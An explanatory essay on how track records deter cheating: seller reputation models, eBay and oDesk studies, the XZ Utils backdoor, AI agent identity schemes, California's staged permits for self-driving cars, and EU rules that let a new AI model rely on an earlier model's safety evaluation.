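Boeing could not drop its name and start again when it lost some of its powers after the 737 MAX crashes, but sellers in online markets often can. Most of their buyers know only their track records. Economists have therefore used these markets to study when a track record deters a seller from cheating. A record is evidence about a seller, but it can also be an asset that the seller would lose by cheating.

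### What a cheat stands to lose

Suppose a seller with a good name earns a premium π in each period, on top of what it could earn without that name. It values a unit of profit in the next period at δ today, where δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If one act of cheating costs the seller its premium in every later period, cheating does not pay as long as the one-off gain G satisfies

G ≤ δπ + δ²π + δ³π + … = δπ/(1 − δ).

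With a premium of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, the seller has 90 at stake. It would cheat to gain 120 but not to gain 60. If buyers notice only half of all cheating, the expected loss from cheating once falls to 45. A more impatient seller, with a discount factor of 0.5, has only 10 at stake even if buyers notice all cheating.

Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, derives a version of this condition and shows how easily it can fail. The seller needs a future in the market. If everyone knows when it will leave and that it cares only about money, it has no reason to be honest in the last period. Buyers will then pay nothing in that period, so the seller has no reason to be honest in the period before, and so on back to the start.

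Honest sellers' products sometimes fail too, so if buyers boycotted a seller forever after one failure, they would eventually drive out every seller. If they forgave at once, they would deter nobody from cheating. In Cabral's model, buyers boycott a seller after any failure, including an honest seller's, for just long enough to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose that a good product costs half its value to make, one good product in ten breaks anyway, and the discount factor is again 0.9. A one-period boycott is then too short, but a two-period boycott is enough.

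The condition must also hold when the temptation is greatest, not just on average. In Cabral's example, a borrower can repay a loan or run off with the money. Running off is most tempting when the borrower's business is earning little, so a lender may have to lend less in bad times to a borrower it would trust with more in good times.

A good record can make a seller try harder or stop trying, depending on what buyers are unsure about. In one of Cabral's models, buyers think the seller may be one of a few whose products never fail. An ordinary seller imitates them, and each success gives it more to lose, so it tries harder until a failure shows that it is ordinary. In another, buyers fear only that the seller is hopeless. One success removes that fear, so the seller has no more reason to try. It keeps trying for longer if buyers think that a good seller can turn into a bad one.

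### Cheap names

A seller who cheats loses the full 90 only if they cannot come back under another name. If a new name is free and earns the full premium at once, a cheat loses nothing. If buyers withhold the premium from every newcomer for three periods, a cheat who starts again loses 9 + 8.1 + 7.29, or about 24. That loss deters cheating only when the gain from it is smaller, however long the seller's record.

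Cabral notes that the cost of starting again under a new name can come from sources such as advertising, low introductory prices or small first loans. The advertising need not be informative, because its only purpose is to make adopting a new name expensive.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, examine whether a community could avoid burdening newcomers in this way. In their model, players from a large group are repeatedly matched at random. They can change their names freely, stay for a limited time, and occasionally make mistakes. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from players with good records. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement can sustain significantly more cooperation.

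If nobody ever made a mistake, the whole group could threaten to stop cooperating after a single betrayal, and it would not need to treat newcomers badly. With occasional mistakes, carrying out this threat would soon end cooperation.

Friedman and Resnick considered two alternatives to dues. An entry fee lets the group trust newcomers immediately, but it keeps out people who would gain too little to justify paying. The group could also give each person one free pseudonym that cannot be replaced. That would preserve some privacy and prevent people from starting over under a new name, but someone has to make sure that nobody gets a second pseudonym.

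Newcomers may face a discount even if nobody intends it. In another of Cabral's models, sellers who fail in their first period change their names and mix with genuine newcomers. Suppose half of all sellers are good, and good sellers succeed 90% of the time and bad ones 50%. There will then be 150 bad sellers with new names for every 110 good ones, because more of the bad sellers have failed and started again. The chance that a new name belongs to a good seller falls from 50% to 42%, and buyers who know this will offer less.

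### Selling a name or staking it on something new

The owner of a good name can also sell it. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, models firms whose only asset is their name. Customers in the model cannot tell good owners from bad ones and do not see when a name changes hands. Buyers will then pay for good names, but there is no equilibrium in which only good owners buy them. A customer who relies on a long record may therefore be dealing with someone who had no part in building it.

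A market for names could still do some good. In Tadelis's *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (2001), the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, so an owner about to retire still loses money by letting customers down. But Filipovich (2000) found that in several model economies with imperfectly informed buyers, trade in names did not improve outcomes and could make them worse.

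A firm can instead put its existing name on a new product, which marketers call umbrella branding. Wernerfelt (1988), in *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality*, treats the established brand as a bond. If the new product disappoints, buyers may conclude that the old one is bad too and stop buying both. A firm that doubted its new product would do better to sell it under another name, so using the brand is a sign of confidence. The signal works only if the brand is valuable enough and buyers do draw that conclusion, because otherwise the firm has too little at risk.

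Hakenes and Peitz, in *Umbrella Branding and the Provision of Quality*, found that a firm using one brand for several products may still choose low quality some of the time. Cabral points out that a firm with a better reputation gains more by extending its brand to a new product but also has more to lose, so the firms with the strongest brands are not necessarily the most willing to extend them.

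Some evidence suggests that buyers punish the parent brand when a new product fails. *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding* (2015) cites a study by Swaminathan and colleagues, who used supermarket scanner data on a food company that had put its brand on a new product. After the product failed, existing customers of the parent brand bought less of that brand. Data from one food company is a narrow basis for a general rule, but Wernerfelt's argument requires buyers to react this way.

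### What a record is worth on eBay

On eBay, buyers and sellers publicly rate each other after a sale. Sellers with better ratings tend to get higher prices, but they may also write better descriptions or sell better goods. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports a randomised experiment that separated these effects. John Swanson, a co-author and experienced dealer in vintage postcards, had a net score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He created seven new seller identities with no ratings and prepared 200 matched pairs of lots. He randomly chose which lot in each pair to sell under his own identity and which under a new one. The two lots went on sale two weeks apart.

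Resnick and colleagues dropped two pairs because of a pricing error. In the other 198, the established identity sold 63% of its lots and the new ones sold 56%. The researchers estimated that buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established seller, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1% to 19%. Some of this premium may have come from loyal customers rather than the public score. People who had previously left Swanson feedback made up 17% of the bidders on the established seller's lots and 11% of those on the new sellers' lots.

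A second experiment tested the effect of bad ratings. The team bought lots from three of the new identities and left one or two negative comments on each, then listed 35 more matched pairs. Sellers with negative ratings sold 40% of their lots, compared with 46% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Resnick and colleagues suspected that most buyers looked only at the net score on the auction page, which had hardly changed.

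If so, the buyers were ignoring useful information. In eBay sales from one day in 1999, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and a clean record received a neutral or negative rating on 0.71% of sales. For similar sellers with one earlier neutral or negative rating, the figure was 2.5%, though that is based on only seven such ratings in 280 sales. Among sellers with 500 or more positive ratings, one earlier neutral or negative rating made no detectable difference.

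Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) followed eBay sellers over time in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* and found a much stronger reaction. A seller's sales grew by 5% a week before its first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week afterwards, a rate that halves sales in a little over eight weeks. Later negative ratings did much less damage but arrived 25% more quickly. Because the study was observational, some of the decline may have come from sellers whose service was already getting worse. Sellers may also have stopped trying once their record was no longer clean, as Cabral's model predicts.

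The premium in the postcard experiment gives a rough idea of how much cheating a good record can deter. On the median lot, which sold for $14.99, it came to about $1.23. A dealer who sells 20 such lots a week earns an extra $25 or so. With a weekly discount factor of 0.99, the good record is worth about $2,400. Taking buyers' money and sending nothing would bring in about $300 a week, so the record is worth about eight weeks of cheating. How well it deters cheating depends on how quickly buyers complain and whether others notice. Cabral and Hortacsu found that sellers received more negative ratings than usual just before they left eBay, which is what one would expect if some were using their good records to cheat buyers before leaving.

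### The cost of refusing a first chance

Making newcomers accept worse terms until they build a reputation protects buyers, but much of the burden falls on honest newcomers. Pallais (2013), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, measured part of that burden on oDesk, a website where employers hired remote workers. An employer who hires an unknown worker spends time explaining and checking the work, and then has to publish a rating that every other employer can use. The worker and later employers get much of the benefit, so too few employers are willing to hire unknown workers.

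Pallais invited data-entry workers to apply for jobs lasting about ten hours. She randomly chose 952 of the 3,767 applicants who asked for $3 an hour or less, hired them, and rated them on their performance. The other 2,815 were the control group. Over the next two months, getting one of these jobs roughly tripled the earnings of workers who had no experience on the site.

The benefit came from the ratings and not merely from being hired, since workers' prospects improved only after their ratings became public. Half of those hired were also eligible for a detailed public comment on their speed and accuracy. These comments helped workers who had done well and hurt those who had done poorly, as informative evaluations should.

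Pallais found that employment rose and wages fell in the types of job her experiment had affected most, compared with the rest of the site, which suggests that the hired workers did not only take jobs from others. Under assumptions she considered plausible, the gains over six months exceeded the cost of the workers' time and her own, even though she had no use for the work. This estimate is less certain than the tripled earnings, because she could randomise workers but not whole job categories.

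oDesk also had a form of vouching. Workers could join an agency, usually run by an established worker, which displayed its average rating on their profiles in return for a share of their earnings. Pallais cites a study by Stanton and Thomas, who found that agency members were much more likely to get a first job and earned more in it. Once employers could see a worker's own ratings, membership brought no further benefit. The agency's record was useful until better evidence was available, but only 7% of the workers Pallais hired belonged to one.

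A short, paid job with a published result can replace some of the waiting newcomers go through to build a reputation. Pallais's results do not show that markets can remove newcomers' disadvantage entirely. If employers welcomed every newcomer, a worker with a bad rating could gain by opening a new account.

### A record built to be abused

In the cases so far, sellers have mostly built good records to earn money from them, but someone can also build one to gain access. XZ Utils is a free data-compression program included in most versions of the Linux operating system, and for years one volunteer did most of the work on it. In 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful improvements. Other unfamiliar accounts complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed the volunteer to accept help. Jia Tan gradually gained the authority to change the code and publish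 new versions.

A new version released in February 2024 contained a backdoor that could have let whoever held a secret key take control of affected computers. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found it the following month while investigating why logins on his machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then the bad code had reached mainly test versions of Linux systems. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

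More than two years of good work did not restrain this contributor, who valued a good name only for the access it brought. Anyone planning such an attack compares the gain with everything they give up to build the record, so longer dues help only by increasing that total. An attacker who loses 24 through dues and gains 500 from the access will still go ahead. Limiting the access that a good record brings is more effective. For example, a project could require a second person to check every release, however trusted its author.

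### AI agents with no history

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks, such as buying goods or writing code, on someone's behalf. Its operator can run a thousand copies under a thousand names, so pseudonyms that are easy to replace are a particularly severe problem. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session. Others could use it to look up safety certificates or past incidents, or to find out whom to contact if the system needs to be shut down. Chan and colleagues compare this to an identifier for one Boeing 747, which also gives access to information about others of the same type. They think identifiers are most justified where a system can have large effects, such as by making payments or contacting people.

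An identifier lets others find a record, but it does not by itself give anyone a reason to protect that record. A chat session that ends in an hour has no future earnings to lose. For reputation to work as a bond, bad conduct in one session has to count against the operator, who will want to run more sessions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) discusses tying an agent's actions to the legal identity of a person or company, which would meet this condition and make it harder to start again under a new name.

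ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for agents that use the Ethereum blockchain, lets any operator register an agent without a central authority's permission. It defines three public registries: one for agents' identities, one for feedback from their clients, and one for the results of checks by third parties, such as repeating a task to see whether the agent did it correctly.

According to the standard's security notes, one person can pose as many clients to inflate an agent's reputation, and users must decide whose feedback to count. If a false review cost five cents to post, a thousand would cost $50. Proof of payment would add little protection, since an operator could pay its own agent and keep the money. eBay had a milder version of this problem. Cabral and Hortacsu (2004), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, suggested that good sellers had a reason to build positive ratings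 by buying things before they started selling.

An ERC-8004 identity is also a token that its owner can transfer. The transfer is visible on the blockchain, so Tadelis's assumption that buyers can't see changes of ownership no longer holds for clients who check. An operator could also sell its whole company without moving the token, or replace the AI model behind an agent and keep the old ratings. Clients would need to know which model and owner had earned each rating.

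An operator could instead deposit money that it would forfeit if its agent misbehaved. ERC-8004 leaves such penalties to separate arrangements. A deposit gives a new agent's operator something to lose before it has built a record. Like Friedman and Resnick's entry fee, though, it would exclude some honest newcomers who could not afford it. It also deters only harm that brings the operator less than the deposit.

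## Staged permits for self-driving cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three kinds of permit for self-driving cars in sequence. The first covers testing with a safety driver who can take over, the second covers testing with nobody at the wheel, and the third covers deployment, meaning use by the public. To move to the next stage, a company must provide evidence from the one before. A company that tests on the state's roads must also show that it could pay $5 million in damages, which gives it something to lose, like the deposit an AI agent's operator might stake.

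The DMV could issue permits for driverless testing and public use from April 2018, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). The DMV proposed an overhaul of its rules in April 2025 and revised the proposal twice (California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*). The new rules, which it adopted on 28 April 2026, set minimum test mileages and added penalties short of suspension.

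### The evidence for each permit

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7* contains the testing rules. Before its cars go on public roads, a company must test them under controlled conditions that simulate the roads and weather where it plans to operate, which the DMV calls the operational design domain. At this stage the DMV also checks the safety drivers' records. In the past three years, each driver must have had no more than one violation point and caused no crash that injured anyone. A driver's good record partly makes up for the software's lack of one, because the driver's job is to catch the software's mistakes.

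Before testing without a driver, the company must cover 50,000 miles in autonomous mode with a driver on board and report the past year's collisions, hard braking and system failures. Deployment without a driver requires another 50,000 miles with the driver's seat empty. The DMV must then be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the rules don't define this phrase. Testing permits last two years, but deployment permits have no expiry date.

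At every stage, the company must now describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for its intended use. Federal regulators had only encouraged companies to publish self-assessments, which tended to be general descriptions of the product. The description California requires includes examples of safety incidents the company has detected and how it dealt with them, so the DMV can consider the company's conduct as well as its mileage.

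The DMV gives limited credit for experience elsewhere. Cars must complete the minimum mileage under DMV permits, so a company with years of driverless service in Arizona must still drive the full minimum in California. For heavy trucks, up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles required at each stage can come from other states.

A company that wants to carry passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates private passenger services. In 2018 the CPUC created pilot permits for free rides, and in 2020 it added deployment permits, which allow fares. The DMV's new rules did not change these requirements. In November 2025 the DMV expanded the area where Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, could operate, but Waymo still needed the CPUC's approval to serve San Diego (CBS News).

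The California State Assembly counted 36 companies with permission to test with a driver and six that had received a permit to test without one. Three had received permits for driverless deployment, the last stage, but only Waymo was still operating under such a permit.

### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, passed every stage. The DMV let it test without drivers in October 2020 and deploy its cars in September 2021. In June 2022 the CPUC let it charge for driverless rides, at first only at night in part of San Francisco. In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides at all hours across the city, although city officials complained that the cars were obstructing fire crews. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet.

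On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise staff met officials the next day. According to the DMV, they showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not mention the dragging. The DMV learned of it from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had intended to rely on the video to show what had happened. Poor internet connections had interrupted it in some meetings. Nobody had pointed out the dragging, although more than 100 employees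 already knew about it. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect. Its grounds included that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV's actions can't show which of these mattered more, because it learned of the dragging and the omission together. The technical fault was serious in itself. When Cruise recalled 950 cars that November to correct the software, it estimated that without the fix a similar collision could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

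The later fines were all for Cruise's lack of candour. The CPUC fined the company $112,500 for withholding information, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, fined it $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Cruise had also settled with the pedestrian for between $8 million and $12 million, according to news reports.

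The fines were tiny compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits was a much heavier penalty, and it suits this kind of offence because regulators depend on companies to report their own failures. A company that conceals one casts doubt on the rest of its record, including the miles it drove to earn its permits. Cruise never carried passengers without a safety driver again. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money the business would need.

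### Penalties short of suspension

In 2023 the California DMV had to ask Cruise to shrink its fleet, because the agency's formal penalties were suspension and revocation. *Order to Adopt Article 3.8*, which contains the new deployment rules, lets the DMV limit a company's fleet, area, hours, road types or weather conditions, or require a human in the car. The DMV normally gives 30 days' notice, but it can act at once against an imminent hazard. The company then has to submit data showing how it has dealt with the problem. The DMV can still suspend a company immediately for misrepresenting safety information.

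There are also smaller penalties. Since July 2026, police have been able to send a company a notice when its car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond. *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that another rule will penalise companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes.

On 11 November 2026 the DMV used its new powers to bar Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. Three of the cars had entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo can still carry passengers on other streets, and it suspended its freeway service in other states voluntarily, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). In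 its published reasons, the DMV cited how the cars drove and did not accuse Waymo of hiding anything.

A narrow restriction is easier to justify than a full suspension when the evidence concerns only one kind of road. It may also keep companies candid, since a company that expects to lose its whole business over one report has more reason to leave something out.

### How many miles prove safety

The usual answer comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They started from the American death rate at the time, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet had the same death rate r per mile, the chance that it would drive n miles without a death would be about e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when

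n = ln 20 ÷ r = 3.00 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

If a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, that record gives 95% confidence that its death rate is below that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

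The 100,000 miles California requires are far too few to measure a system's death rate. A system ten times as deadly as human drivers would have about a 99% chance of covering that distance without killing anyone. The mileage rule can expose common faults, but the DMV must rely on the safety case for evidence about rare ones.

Injuries are more useful because they happen more often. The table uses Kalra and Paddock's human rates. The last column is a rough estimate for a fleet like Waymo's, assuming that trips average five miles. Waymo makes over half a million trips a week, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

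| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one for 95% confidence | Time at 2.5 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 110 weeks |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 11 days |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 4 to 5 days |

### Waymo's record and its critics

Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company had reported 127 million driverless miles across its cities by September 2025. At the death rate for human drivers in Kalra and Paddock's study, that distance would result in between one and two deaths.

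By then, two people had died in crashes involving Waymo cars. In San Francisco, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck him. Neither crash suggests that Waymo's software drove badly, but a fair comparison can exclude them only if the human figure also excludes deaths in which a driver was merely in the way. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a prominent critic of the industry's safety claims, has argued, correctly on these figures, that Waymo has not driven far enough to support claims about deaths.

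The evidence on injuries is much stronger, though Waymo's own staff wrote most of the main studies. Their adjustment for unreported injury crashes, which federal researchers put at 32% of the total, is disputed. Without it, an 82% reduction would become about 74%, so the adjustment accounts for little of the reduction. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used insurance claims instead of police reports. It counted two injury claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers.

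Outsiders can check some of this, because companies must report crashes to NHTSA and the agency publishes the data. The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it put more cars on the road.

### New cities, roads, vehicles and software

Waymo's injury record has carried over fairly well to new cities. Its figures show fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo now operates in 15 cities and prepares for each with closed-course trials and phased tests on public roads.

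An average can hide a fault that appears in one particular situation, and most of Waymo's recalls have been for faults of this kind. In 2024 it recalled 444 cars after two of them hit the same pickup truck, which was being towed at an odd angle. In 2025 it recalled about 1,200 over collisions with gates and chains, and later more than 3,000 that might pass a stopped school bus. The Austin school district had reported several cases of cars passing stopped buses, including some after Waymo had updated the software. In 2026 Waymo recalled cars after some had driven into standing water.

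Freeways are the clearest example of a developer's track record not carrying over to new conditions. Waymo had a long record on ordinary streets when it began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. It paused the service in May 2026 because of incidents in construction zones, recalled about 3,800 cars in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Incidents in November showed that an update had not solved the problem. According to Freedom Bunker's account of the recall filing, the cars sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone or gave priority to avoiding other hazards.

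By the same arithmetic, a fix is hard to verify. If cars had been entering closed construction zones once every million freeway miles, Waymo would need three million freeway miles without an entry to be 95% confident that the update had lowered the rate. The ban makes those miles harder to collect, though Engadget reports that Waymo may test on freeways outside California with safety drivers.

In California, a company must apply to change its permit and drive another 25,000 test miles before it extends driverless service to a new area, road type or vehicle model, or changes its hours. The rule covers many of the changes that might make a company's earlier record irrelevant. Waymo, for example, built most of its record with Jaguar cars carrying 29 cameras and five lidars (laser distance sensors). Its newer system has 13 cameras and four lidars. The reduction may be harmless, but Waymo has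 to show that the new vehicle is safe.

Software updates are not on the list of changes that require a new application. A company could therefore replace much of its driving software without applying, but would have to apply to start operating an hour earlier in the morning. This gap resembles the one that let Boeing give MCAS more power by changing a table of values. Requiring an application for every update would be impractical and would delay fixes for faults in cars already on the road. The DMV could instead require companies to report crashes by software version and to release major updates to part of the fleet first.

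Such reports would quickly reveal an update that caused many more injuries. The table's figure of 11 days is optimistic, because it assumes that the whole fleet uses the new version and injures nobody. A fleet with 82% fewer injuries than human drivers would still have about a 40% chance of at least one injury over 3.9 million miles, so confirming that an update was safe would often take longer. No version is likely to stay in use for the 110 weeks that the test for deaths requires, so the evidence on deaths has to come largely from earlier versions.

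## European rules that let one AI model stand on another's evaluation

The European Union expects the developer of a highly capable AI model to assess each new model before release, but lets the developer skip parts of the assessment if the new model appears no more dangerous than an earlier one. California, by contrast, does not make a driverless-car company apply again when it updates its software.

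The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks from the most advanced capabilities. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but the Act is vague about how they should do this.

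A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds detail to the Act's rules. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. CSET says companies that follow the Code get a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they comply with the Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who drafted the safety chapter, are more cautious. They write in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

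The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, explains in its *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) that the duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them by demanding information, gaining access to models and ordering recalls began on 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Henry Papadatos doubted that fines would deter frontier developers, many of which spent far more than they earned.

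### Which models can serve as a reference

Under the safety chapter, a developer doing a full assessment identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the developer adds safeguards and starts again. The assessment must always consider these risks: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the model. The developer reports the result to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

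The developer should give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, but the Code does not require it to wait for the Office's approval. The developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

A developer can lighten the assessment by showing that its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model's developer makes this claim separately for each risk, so a model might qualify for manipulation but not for cyberattacks. The reference model has to meet three conditions:

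- It has completed the full assessment with acceptable risks, and the AI Office has its report. A model that was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 also qualifies.
- The developer of the new model knows enough about the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

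The exception for older models resembles the American rule that lets medical devices from before 1976 serve as predicates without having been reviewed. Because developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, a new model's exemption could depend on a reference model whose own assessment is unfinished. Only the third condition would then protect against a poor reference, and it works only if someone has found a problem.

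The second condition mostly limits developers to comparisons with their own models. Under the Code, a developer is presumed to know enough about a model it made. For anyone else's model, the same presumption applies only if the developer has all the information it would need to carry out the full assessment, including the model's parameters (the numbers set during training). Rivals seldom share that much, and benchmark scores and published documents would not normally be enough, since they reveal little about training data, internal safeguards or how the model behaves with those safeguards removed.

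### How similar the new model has to be

The new model must also meet three conditions. First, after identifying the risks, the developer must not reasonably foresee the new model causing the harm in a materially different way. For example, a model that can operate laboratory equipment might create a route to a biological weapon that a model limited to answering questions does not.

Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on every relevant "light-weight" benchmark. Those benchmarks must be at least state of the art. The developer can disregard a minor increase in ability if it does not materially increase the risk.

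Third, the developer must not know of any difference between the two models in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk materially, and must have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has increased. The developer must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in what it knows about the reference model.

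The word "known" in the third condition gives developers a reason not to look too hard. The chapter partly counters this by requiring open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour. It also requires the developer to explain in its report how both models meet their conditions. The AI Office can then challenge the comparison, but the model may already be on sale.

### What the developer no longer has to do

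For each risk where the new model qualifies, the developer can skip independent external evaluation before release. It also does not have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

The developer also does not have to publish a summary of its report. If all its models qualify, it does not have to publish a summary of its safety framework either. Developers must normally update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, but a model that qualifies for every identified risk is exempt.

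Other duties remain, including the developer's own evaluations, monitoring after release and reporting of serious incidents. *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) describes a larger reduction in work. Campos, the founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, gives the example of Anthropic training its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If Anthropic shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it will have "very few specific things to do" for them.

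The named exemptions do not go that far, but the chapter also states that developers need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate to a model's risks. How much work this saves the developer of a smaller model will depend on how the AI Office interprets that principle.

### A smaller model and an upgrade

Suppose a developer has released a model called Large after a full assessment with outside evaluators. It now wants to release Small, a cheaper model, and Large 2, which it has trained from scratch. The table gives invented scores on one benchmark for each risk. Assume two points is a negligible margin.

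| Risk | Large (reference) | Small | Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 62% | 41% | 63% |
| Cyberattacks | 48% | 29% | 66% |
| Loss of control | 35% | 22% | 36% |
| Harmful manipulation | 57% | 55% | 57% |

Small scores lower than Large on everything. If Small has the same safeguards and no new ways to cause harm, it can qualify for all four risks, and the developer doesn't need outside evaluators.

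Now suppose the developer sells Small as an app that runs offline on a phone, without the filter that stops Large from answering questions about weapons. Small contains less knowledge than Large, but its users can access all of it. The missing filter is a known difference in safeguards that could materially increase the risk, so Small can no longer rely on Large's evaluation for weapons, even though it scored 21 points lower than Large.

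Large 2 fails the test for cyberattacks, where its score has risen by 18 points. Its score for loss of control is within the margin, but if it can work unsupervised for days when Large could manage only an hour, that should rule it out for this risk too. The developer would then need outside evaluators for these two risks but could skip them for weapons and manipulation. It would still have to update its report every six months if Large 2 is among its most capable models, because the exemption from those updates requires Large 2 to qualify for every risk.

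It is less clear whether the developer must publish a summary of its report. The chapter waives this requirement for "a similarly safe or safer model" but does not specify for which risks. The safer interpretation is that the model must qualify for all of them. Otherwise, a developer might skip the summary because of a good result on manipulation even though the cyber risk had grown.

The answer would differ if the developer had made Large 2 by training Large further. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates frontier models, quotes Commission guidelines under which later development from the same large pre-training run counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer would then have to finish updating its assessment of Large before releasing the change.

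### When the reference model fails

Suppose criminals later find a reliable way around Large's filter and use the model in a serious attack, so that it no longer counts as a safe reference. The developer then has six months to find another reference for Small or carry out all the assessment work it had skipped. Large 2 could be the new reference for cyberattacks and loss of control, but it would be a doubtful choice for weapons and manipulation because its own assessment of those risks relied on Large.

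The developer still cannot ignore a known danger during the six months. Serious incidents and near misses involving a "similar model" are among the reasons for updating a model's report, and that term covers both the reference model and models that relied on it. If the update finds that Small's risks are unacceptable, the developer must restrict it, add safeguards or withdraw it. Problems with either the reference model or the newer model can therefore count against the other, whereas a medical device can keep its clearance after its predicate is recalled.

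### What short benchmarks can show

A light benchmark can give the wrong result by chance. Suppose the reference model solves 60% of the tasks on four benchmarks of 200 tasks each, and the models' results vary independently. The difference between two models' scores on one benchmark has a standard deviation of about five points. An equally capable model would score no higher on all four benchmarks only about 7% of the time, so a rule with no margin would refuse most models that deserve to pass.

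A margin of five points would let just over half of equally capable models through, but a model that was truly five points better on one benchmark and equal on the others would also pass about a third of the time. Larger benchmarks mostly solve this problem. If each had 2,000 tasks and the margin were two points, about two-thirds of equally capable models would pass, but only about 2% of models that were five points better on one benchmark. Automated tests of this size are often cheap to run, so the AI Office could reasonably ask for them.

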